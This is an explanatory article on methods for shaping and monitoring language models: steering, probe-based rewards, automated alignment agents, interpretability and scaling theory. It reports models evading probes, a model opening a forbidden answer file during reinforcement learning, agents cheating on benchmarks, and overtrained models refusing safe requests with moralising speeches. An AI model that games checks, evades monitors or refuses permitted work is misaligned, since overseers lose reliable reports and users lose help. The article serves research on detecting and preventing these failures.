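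At the start, a and b are both 0, so the output is m, but the training target is m + s. The developer knows that h₁ stands for pirate speech and blocks every change to a. The output is still wrong by (1 − b)s, so each training step raises b by η(1 − b), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, b reaches 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.88 after 20. The model now talks like a pirate, but a probe on h₁ would detect nothing because h₁ is still 0. Blocking h₂ as well would remove the arithmetic.

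*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a two-layer linear network. When a fixed direction is blocked, the weights along it stop changing, but the network begins relearning the unwanted concept from the first step, along another direction that already affects the output.

Updating the blocked direction during training did not solve the problem either. In a single run of a slightly larger network, the researchers found the concept's current direction and blocked it again at regular intervals. With 20 or more steps between updates, the network had time to rebuild the concept in a form that a new linear probe could read. With 10 or fewer steps, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network still used the concept: its accuracy stayed at about 80%, and without the concept it could have reached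 at most 65%.

The network had switched to a non-linear code, roughly the product of the concept (s) and another feature (t). If s and t are each either 1 or −1, and t takes both values equally often, the product averages 0 for either value of s, so a linear probe cannot recover s from it. A later layer that also receives t can recover s by multiplying the product by t again.

### Taking away the reason to learn

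Several other methods change what the model needs to learn. In the example, suppose the developer adds s to the output during training. The output is then already m + s, so there is no error to correct and b stays at 0. When the developer stops adding s after training, the model does arithmetic in plain English.

Preventative steering corrects training while it runs by adding a steering vector for the unwanted trait, then removing it after training. This can be a persona vector, which represents a character trait such as sycophancy. Persona vectors can also help forecast a dataset's effects on a model. The forecast is based on how much further the dataset's answers point along the vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts.

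Inoculation prompting uses words instead of a vector. *Steering RL Training* describes it as a system prompt that elicits the unwanted behaviour during training and is absent during testing. For example, the prompt "talk like a pirate" already explains the pirate speech in the training text.

Concept ablation fine-tuning deletes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains, so it must learn the task without them. This is similar to blocking a direction, and the concept may return in the same way. It can also remove too much, as when Nadaf's model failed to learn even the narrow behaviour in its training data. Gradient routing sends the updates from chosen examples to a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later remove.

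Fel and colleagues compared some of these methods on a case in which DPO training on preference data makes the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more sycophantic. They measured sycophancy by how often the model gave up its answer to a factual question when the user objected. The cause is hard to find in the data. A language model classified less than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones. The researchers also scored the data with a sycophancy vector and removed 30,000 pairs, but this reduced sycophancy only slightly. The words that activated the vector most looked much like those that activated random vectors, which casts doubt on forecasts that project data onto a trait vector.

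The researchers wanted to keep what the model gained from DPO without the extra sycophancy. Inoculation prompting, data filtering and a penalty on individual answers reduced sycophancy only to the extent that they also reduced what else the model learned, so a lower learning rate would have done about as well. Preventative steering did better. The researchers suspect that the other three methods need examples that clearly show the behaviour, but here the model picks it up from small differences spread over the whole dataset.

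### Penalising what the model relies on

The method that worked best on sycophancy adds a penalty for relying on a concept. At each step, it measures how strongly the concept is present in the activations and multiplies this by the rate at which the model's preference between two answers changes as the concept gets stronger. It then squares this product, multiplies it by a coefficient λ, and adds the result to the training loss. If the concept's strength is 2 and each extra unit raises the preference score by 0.3, the reliance is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36λ. The model may still represent sycophancy, but using it to choose an answer increases the loss.

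With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept almost all of its gains on standard tests. The method also worked on Olmo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Although the penalty uses feedback during training, the researchers chose its strength, λ, by trial and error, testing values between 0.1 and 1.

The same kind of penalty can determine which of two rules a model learns when both fit the data. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on photos in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Penalties on reliance raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. To find the direction for "background", they used 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds. They therefore still needed images that separated the two rules,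 and they had to know that the background was the problem.

### Probes as rewards

Reinforcement learning can use a probe's reading as part of the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters.

1. One probe finds the factual claims in the model's answer, and a second estimates whether each is false.
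2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it.
3. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores serve as the main part of the reward.

The probes learned from labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced by checking claims with web searches. Once trained, they cost about 90 times less per graded correction than Gemini.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from a change in what the model wrote by itself. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Without reinforcement learning, the model with the same detector and inserted corrections produced about 31% fewer false claims, roughly half of the full effect. The system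 is therefore mostly an example of closed-loop control while the model is in use.

Side effects were small on the measures Prasad and colleagues checked. Scores on ten standard tests changed little, and the largest drop was two points, on a test of general knowledge. The model made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it had not become more accurate by saying less. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistakes it makes consistently would affect both.

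### Does the model learn to fool the probe?

The main objection to such training is that it may make the probe unreliable. A model can lower a probe's reading by behaving better, or by representing the same behaviour in a way that the probe does not detect. If training rewards the second as much as the first, the behaviour can persist without the developer being able to detect it with the probe. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, TIME's report on the paper by Fel and colleagues, that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

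McGrath accepts that naive versions fail in this way. His solution is to run the probe on a copy of the model whose weights are frozen. The copy reads the text written by the model being trained, and the probe scores the copy's activations. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the hallucination work, explains that the gradient cannot flow through the probe, so the model can improve its score only by writing different text. After training, Prasad and colleagues' reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's.

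Fel and colleagues tested the reply more directly by comparing ways of connecting the probe. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into a target. The prompt gave a range for the target. A file contained the exact number, but the model had instructions not to open it. The model could solve the task honestly because the target was always the lowest number in the range. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

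The researchers then used a probe for forbidden actions to penalise attempts. They compared each attempt's highest probe reading with those of 31 other attempts at the same puzzle, and subtracted up to 0.4 points of reward for every standard deviation above the average. Cheating almost disappeared, and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%. Discarding the attempts that cheated instead worked in only one of three runs.

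The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, on which the researchers had not trained the models.

| Training on the number puzzles | Opened the chess file | Solved the chess puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| With a penalty from the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
| With a penalty from a frozen model's activations | At most 0.4% | 71% |

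The paper describes the frozen model in one place as the larger Qwen3.6-35B and elsewhere as a copy of the original. If it was the larger model, its size may explain some of the advantage.

A second experiment trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to stop giving harmful answers. In both experiments, the researchers checked how well the original probe worked after training. On both scales in the table, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

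| What the probe detects | Before training | After training with the gradient flowing through the probe | After training with the score used only as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

The objection is therefore right about training through the probe. After 400 such updates, one model's probe scored 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. The reply also has support, since probes used only as rewards lost much less accuracy. Even where the original probe failed, a new linear probe trained on the altered model mostly recovered what the original had detected.

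But a frozen copy protects only the activations that the probe reads, and the model can still learn to produce text that scores well without being good. In the second experiment, a reward from the frozen copy cut the harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% after training through the probe. With longer training, their answers became moralising speeches or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless on the frozen copy.

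McGrath also proposes using separate tools for training and testing. Fast tools such as sparse autoencoders would guide the training, and slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. He calls all such solutions hypothetical, and notes that tools sharing an assumption can fail together. For example, when Fel and colleagues used a linear method to erase background information from a middle layer of the bird classifier, a newly trained linear probe scored only 0.59, while a non-linear one scored above 0.98. A developer who had used one linear tool for training and another for testing would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

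It is also unclear how these methods would work at full scale. According to Booth, the models are roughly 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate, but larger models trained for longer might also learn more ways to evade them. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who was not an author, told Booth that the technique could be a breakthrough, but that its use will depend partly on whether the gains justify the work of finding and interpreting the internal patterns.

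### Fast trial and error

Developers can also speed up the older loop of training, testing and trying again by letting AI agents run it. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, later used agents to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

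For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each test took about half an hour on one processor. The agents could see one another's results, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

The score for each safety test is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. If a model is honest in 60% of cases before training and in 90% after, the method has closed (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, scores of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

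To detect side effects, Chen and colleagues measured general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval. This is more lenient than Raj's rule for steering, which rejected a setting unless the data showed the loss was small. For example, if a test has 500 questions and the original model gets 70% right, both intervals extend about 4 points either way, so a method could pass despite a loss of nearly 8 points. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claims in its abstract to preserve general capability, while the retitled version says "largely preserving".

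Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a safety test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals by experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

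In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours and just over 50 attempts, it found a set of 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. These figures come from an automated audit of the same ten failures, so they don't show that the two versions were almost equally safe in general.

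When a failure has a good test, quick trials can replace much of the need for prediction. Nobody had to know in advance which method would reduce deception, because the agents could measure each one and discard those that failed. But this approach works only for failures that someone has already thought to measure. It also can't rule out very rare failures, because by the rule of three that would take too many trials. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and tests that long would allow far fewer attempts than half-hour experiments do.

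Trial and error can also produce false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Fixed benchmarks reduce this risk only if they measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

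They also propose using predictions to guide training. One model would forecast whether an intervention will work, so developers can save long experiments for the most promising ideas. Another would learn from past generations of models which new failures to expect in the next, and could flag risky training data before anyone uses it.

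## Would understanding the internal mechanism give exact control?

Trial and error can only fix failures that someone has thought to measure. A developer who knew how a model works inside might find a failure before it appeared in any test. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes the hope that, if researchers solved interpretability, developers could switch off the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, strengthen the parts they want, and see exactly why a model had behaved strangely. The reasoning is that anyone who knows what each part of a mechanism does and how the parts combine can calculate the effect of a change before making it.

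Suppose a model computes a refusal score s = 3h − 2hf, where h is 1 if the request is harmful, f is 1 if the user presents it as fiction, and each is otherwise 0. A developer can use the formula to predict that forcing h from 0 to 1 will raise the score by 3 for an ordinary request and by 1 for a fictional one. The prediction will be wrong if the developer's tool for changing h also changes f. If the real score depends on something the formula leaves out, the prediction will be wrong whenever that quantity changes. A developer who had studied h only in ordinary requests would miss the interaction and expect a rise of 3 for fictional requests too. Exact control through understanding therefore requires identifying the right parts, accounting for all of them, and knowing how they interact.

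### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers found early on that single neurons, the obvious candidates for a network's parts, in many cases respond to several things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap.

With two neurons, three features can point 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The state is the sum of the features that are present. A later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction.

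| Features present | State | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, relu sets the negative readings of the other two features to zero and the result is correct. When A and B are both present, each reads at half its strength, and when all three are present they cancel out. In a network with more features, this interference can also produce a reading for a feature that isn't there. In an example from *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

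This works if a network's features rarely occur together. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.03% of inputs, compared with 50% if each is present half the time. The same article describes a small network that Anthropic trained to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature, and the network did not learn the other 370.

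Superposition would explain some of the side effects of steering. Adding one unit of A to an input that contains B lowers the reading for B from 1 to 0.5, even though the developer changed only A. Steering also makes interference more frequent. If the developer adds A to every input, interference occurs whenever B or C is present, which is about 2% of inputs, compared with 0.03% without steering.

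### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

If features overlap in this way, the right units to study are directions in activation space rather than individual neurons, and researchers have to find those directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

1. Record a model's activations x on a large amount of text.
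2. Multiply x by a matrix, add a constant to each result and apply relu. This gives a strength f(i) for every feature in a dictionary that has more entries than x has numbers.
3. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add them up to get a reconstruction x̂.
4. Adjust the matrix, the constants and the directions to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f(i).

The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second keeps the strengths low so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

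This compromise produces errors even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose λ is 1 and one feature of length 1 is present with a strength of 3. The SAE minimises (3 − f)² + f, which gives f = 2.5 instead of 3. If the true strength is 0.4, the minimum is at f = 0 and the feature disappears from the description. Some newer designs instead allow a fixed number of active features. They avoid understating the strength but still drop the weakest features when more than that number are present.

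The reconstruction error is the remainder, x − x̂. Even a small error can matter if later layers respond strongly to it. A developer who reads or steers only the listed features doesn't know what the error contributes to the behaviour. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has suggested that a large part of what happens in neural networks may be effectively unobservable "dark matter".

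SAEs trained on the same model can also find different features. In the two-neuron example, an SAE with three dictionary entries represents the state (0.5, 0.87) as A plus B, with a total strength of 2. An SAE with a fourth entry can point that entry directly at the state, for a total strength of 1. Both reconstruct the state perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours the combined feature. If A stands for dogs and B for snow, the larger SAE has a "dog" feature that does not activate for dogs in the snow. A developer who switched that feature off to stop the model from mentioning dogs would miss those cases. The value of λ and the random starting values also affect which features an SAE learns.

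The training objective doesn't determine which dictionary is right. The usual summary scores don't either, because they often can't show whether an SAE has found something the model learned or a pattern already in the model's input. The Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone* explains a lyric that mocks SAE training as more art than science. It also mentions that SAEs do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection.

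### Are neurons the right parts after all?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to single neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. They then used neurons to trace which parts of a model lead to a given output.

In his essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the much stronger claim that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked for a single description and found that the neuron responds to V shapes. Hindustan Times adds that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables,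 but not to a snail.

When a neuron responds to several things, Cammarata thinks the responses usually grew out of one another, which he calls recursive generalisation. In one language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found they were words containing "pr".

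His figures come from two language models. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. He also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay at length and warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The two GPT-2 XL figures were also produced with different tools. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about 4 percentage points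 either way, so the 70% estimate depends far more on how "one main meaning" is defined.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but not a significant update for the field, and said several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

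His other objection is that people who understand some of what a neuron does may not be able to guarantee that they have seen all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check every pair by hand, and a plan could involve more than two neurons.

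If the goal is exact control, the objection is hard to answer with a list of neuron meanings, because a label describes what makes a neuron active, not how much the rate of a behaviour will change when a developer switches the neuron off. Switching off the "iy" neuron might also affect sentences about home repairs. If 3% of a million neurons remain unexplained, any of those 30,000 could cause the side effects.

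Cammarata would reply that understanding one part of a network makes the others easier to understand. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each solved clue limits the possible answers to the others, so explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the part that matters. He expects "deception", for example, to consist of smaller mechanisms that nobody would find by looking for deception directly. But he calls it highly speculative that this kind of understanding might be most of what developers need, and a technical companion paper has not yet appeared.

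### Editing one part of a structure

A direct way to test an account of a model's parts is to change one part and see whether the model responds as predicted. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, using a method called DISCOVER. DISCOVER starts from a problem with adding up features. If a sentence's activations were simply the sum of a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activations.

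DISCOVER assumes that the model combines each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. It represents the pair by the outer product of two vectors, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. Suppose the filler vectors are (2, 1) for cats and (1, 3) for dogs, and the role vectors are (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. The outer product then puts the subject's filler vector in the first column of a matrix and the object's in the second.

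| Sentence | Plain sum of the two nouns | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |

In a real model, the columns would not be visible, so DISCOVER also fits a matrix W that stretches and rotates the result and a constant vector b. Its formula for the activations is

E = W(Σ filler(i) ⊗ role(i)) + b

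where ⊗ is the outer product. The researchers specify the fillers and roles, and training finds the numbers that bring E as close as possible to the model's activations. Because the formula is a sum, anyone can edit one part of it: subtract the term for "dogs as object", add the term for "foxes as object", and leave everything else alone.

McCoy and colleagues applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. First they replaced the model's activations for the varying part of each prompt, at every layer, with the values from the formula. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic, by only 2.4 percentage points. Then they edited single parts in 31 ways, and on average the answer changed as expected in 90.3% of cases.

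| Edit | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Change a number in a calculation | 3 becomes 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so the answer should change from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | The program's output should change to match | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective | "Polite" moves from the tourists to the economists who stopped them | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | "Near the famous runner" moves from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

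These predictions are stronger than the forecasts made for steering, because the researchers knew in advance which answer the model should give to a particular prompt, not just whether a rate should rise or fall. The formula also worked for combinations that were not used to fit it. When the researchers fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject, which is some evidence about the range of inputs for which it is valid.

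The experiments also show that a model can spread one piece of information over the activations of many tokens. Changing the activations only at the edited word worked almost as well as the full edit when the researchers replaced a word or number, but much less well when they changed its role. A developer who edited one location would therefore have changed only part of the information about structure.

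The method requires knowing the structure beforehand. McCoy and colleagues could choose the roles because they wrote the prompts from fixed patterns in which every word had a clear position. Nobody knows the fillers and roles of sycophancy. The edits also make the model answer as if it had received a different input, which a developer could usually achieve by changing the prompt. Making a model respond differently to the same input, for example by correcting a user instead of agreeing, is a different problem. The remaining 10% of cases also matter, although some may be the model's own mistakes, since the model solves only 76% of the logic problems without any edit.

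Real activations also don't follow the formula perfectly. In an earlier experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's activations at the full stop. The decoders did better with the formula's values than with the activations they were trained on. The researchers take this to mean that the model uses the structure, but with noise.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) applies a related idea to code. It treats what a program computes, its programming language and its strategy as separate factors in the activations, and edits them at different strengths.

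### Turning an explanation into a proof

An edit that works 90% of the time does not guarantee the result on the next input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of models' internal mechanisms to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The models were small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list.

If a list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible lists. Running the model on all of them would prove its accuracy, but the same approach is hopeless for longer inputs. An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose it holds that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. We could then check a few quantities in the weights:

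1. The largest number gets at least 90% of the attention.
2. Full attention to a number gives it a lead of at least 5 points over any other.
3. Full attention to a different number reduces that lead to no less than −10.

The correct answer then leads by at least 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points, so the model is right. Checking these quantities takes thousands of comparisons between pairs of numbers instead of 17 million runs. If the largest number were guaranteed only 60% of the attention, the bound would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, and the proof would fail even if the model always gave the right answer. Counting every list where the proof fails as an error gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

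Interval verification also uses the weights to bound a network's outputs, but it follows the arithmetic without an explanation of what the network is doing. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding of the model led to more efficient proofs, and that a tighter bound indicated a more faithful explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A developer could in principle run such a program on an edited model's weights before anyone uses the model. That would meet the third test of exactness, a prediction with a proven margin, as long as the explanation still fitted after the edit.

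The models in these proofs have one layer and no feed-forward networks or normalisation, whereas large language models have many layers with both. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Size is one obstacle. Another is the small, apparently patternless errors that every explanation leaves, because a worst-case proof must allow for all of them pushing in the wrong direction. For example, if the correct answer leads by 5 points and 100 errors could each reduce that lead by 0.1, the worst-case loss is 10 points and the proof fails. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of errors as a key obstacle.

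### Estimating a rare failure without waiting for it

Gross and colleagues suggest analysing a typical case instead of the worst case. Suppose that each of the 100 leftover terms is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, independently of the others. They cancel the 5-point lead only if at least 75 are negative, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. This calculation requires no trials, whereas testing would take more than ten million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is this low, by the rule of three. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, takes a similar approach to estimating the probabilities of rare outputs from a model's internal structure.

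Such an estimate is not a proof, and it can be badly wrong if the terms depend on one another. If the same 100 terms always change sign in groups of four, they act like 25 terms of 0.4. At least 19 of those must be negative to cancel the lead, and the probability rises to 0.7%, about 26,000 times the first estimate. The size and average of each term are the same in both cases, so to know which estimate applies, a developer has to know how the parts of the network vary together, including on the unusual inputs that cause most failures. Users who search for a jailbreak are looking for inputs that make many terms negative at once.

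Other researchers try to reduce the number of tests. In May 2026, Goodfire published Aranguri and Pernice's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled run of the model). A 30-fold reduction would cut three million rollouts to 100,000, which is practical for short answers but not for tasks that take a model days.

### Full explanation or useful interventions

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to explain. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It acknowledges that some researchers have moved to more pragmatic approaches, but argues that knowing the mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. As evidence of progress, it points to circuits (small sets of connected parts that carry out a task) that are becoming simpler and match the network's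 behaviour under strict tests.

The ambitious aim would deliver exact control only if the explanation covered a whole large model and left too little unexplained to change the behaviours a developer cares about. Cammarata's audits suggest that AI tools may be able to label millions of neurons. But researchers would also have to show how those neurons work together and derive from that how often each behaviour occurs. A good test would be to predict how interventions not used to build the explanation affect a behaviour such as sycophancy, rather than the position of an adjective, on new kinds of input.

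Pragmatic researchers ask only whether an intervention works better than the alternatives. Prasad and colleagues reduced false claims with probes, and Fel and colleagues kept sycophancy down with a penalty, without a full account of how either model works. *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people likewise used steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. But this approach lacks a reliable forecast, with a known error, of how strong an intervention should be and what side effects it will have, so developers have to search for the right setting each time. Such a forecast could come from measurements alone, but Mill's problem of establishing the range of inputs for which it is valid would remain.

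## Can a theory of learning predict behaviour?

Researchers can study how training shapes a network instead of taking the finished network apart. With a good theory of training, a developer might be able to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before anyone trains it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because it describes how data and the training algorithm move a model's weights, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. Its best predictions so far concern the loss and the settings of the training algorithm, so its use for behavioural control depends on how closely behaviour follows from these.

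### Five kinds of evidence

Simon and colleagues see complexity as the main obstacle to a theory of learning, because billions of weights interact during training. But they give five reasons to think that simpler rules exist.

1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. A network without non-linear functions, for example, learns the strongest patterns in its data first.
2. Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones, just as the gas laws ignore single molecules.
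3. Some overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple empirical laws.
4. Researchers can work out separately what many hyperparameters do. These are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate.
5. Networks with different designs and data often develop similar internal representations, though how similar they look depends on the measure.

One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. When every training step uses the whole dataset, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. A model with one weight w and loss ½cw² shows why 2/η is the limit. Its sharpness is c, and each step multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a sharpness of 150, the factor is −0.5, so w gets closer to the minimum at 0 with each step. At 250, the factor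 is −1.5, so w overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it each time. In a real network, these growing swings push the weights towards regions where the loss curves less.

Learning mechanics aims to predict the average case accurately, not to provide guarantees for the worst case. A behaviour rate is an average, so the theory could in principle predict one, but it would not prove that a rate is zero.

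### Extrapolating the loss

For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Scaling laws describe how it falls as developers use more parameters, data or computing power. For the number of parameters N, a common form is

L(N) = E + A/N^a

E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. A and the exponent a determine how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it shrinks as the model grows. Suppose a developer trains models of three sizes and gets the losses in the first three rows of the table.

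| Parameters | Loss | Part above E |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 million | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 billion | 2.25 (forecast) | 0.25 |
| 100 billion | 2.13 (forecast) | 0.13 |

The loss falls by 1.00 and then by 0.50, so each tenfold increase in size halves the part above E. This gives E = 2, a = 0.30 and A = 256, and the developer can calculate the last two rows without training those models. Small measurement errors grow in the forecast. If the third loss had been measured as 2.52, the forecast for 100 billion parameters would be 2.18.

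This nearly passes the second test of exactness, a prediction of size made in advance, but it predicts the loss, not a behaviour. The exponent comes from measurements rather than theory. Simon and colleagues write that nobody can yet reliably calculate such exponents beforehand in realistic settings.

There has been progress in one case, where the amount of training text limits performance. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the scaling exponent from two properties of the text. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given n earlier tokens, approaches its floor as n^(−γ). With P tokens of training text, random noise hides correlations weaker than about 1/√P, so a model can use only about P^(1/(2β)) earlier tokens. The loss above the floor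 then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

If β were 1, for example, a hundred times as much text would let the model use ten times as many earlier tokens. That would cut the loss above the floor by about half for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories with a measured γ of 0.325. The predicted exponents matched those of small GPT-2 and LLaMA-type models on TinyStories and on Wikipedia text. The formula has no adjustable numbers, but the researchers needed a trained model to estimate γ. The formula also assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within its reach, and the researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

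### Tuning a small model for a large one

A learning rate that suits a small network can ruin the training of a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that the best rate for a simple image classifier changed about tenfold as the number of neurons per layer grew from 256 to 8,192.

The paper explains this with a network of width n, which multiplies its input by each of n weights U, multiplies each result by the matching weight in V, and adds the products. A training step adds a multiple θ of U to V. The output for an input of 1 then changes by θ times the sum of the squares of U, which is about θn if each weight in U has a typical size of 1. The same step changes the output a hundred times as much at width 10,000 as at width 100. Dividing the learning rate for V by n removes this dependence.

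The maximal update parameterisation (µP) applies such corrections throughout the network. The table shows the corrections for Adam, a common training algorithm, assuming that a learning rate of 0.003 works best at width 256.

| Setting | How it changes with width n | Width 256 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, input layer | Stays the same | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Learning rate, hidden and output layers | 1/n | 0.003 | 0.00009 |
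| Typical size of starting weights, hidden layers | 1/√n | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Typical size of starting weights, output layer | 1/n | 0.0039 | 0.00012 |

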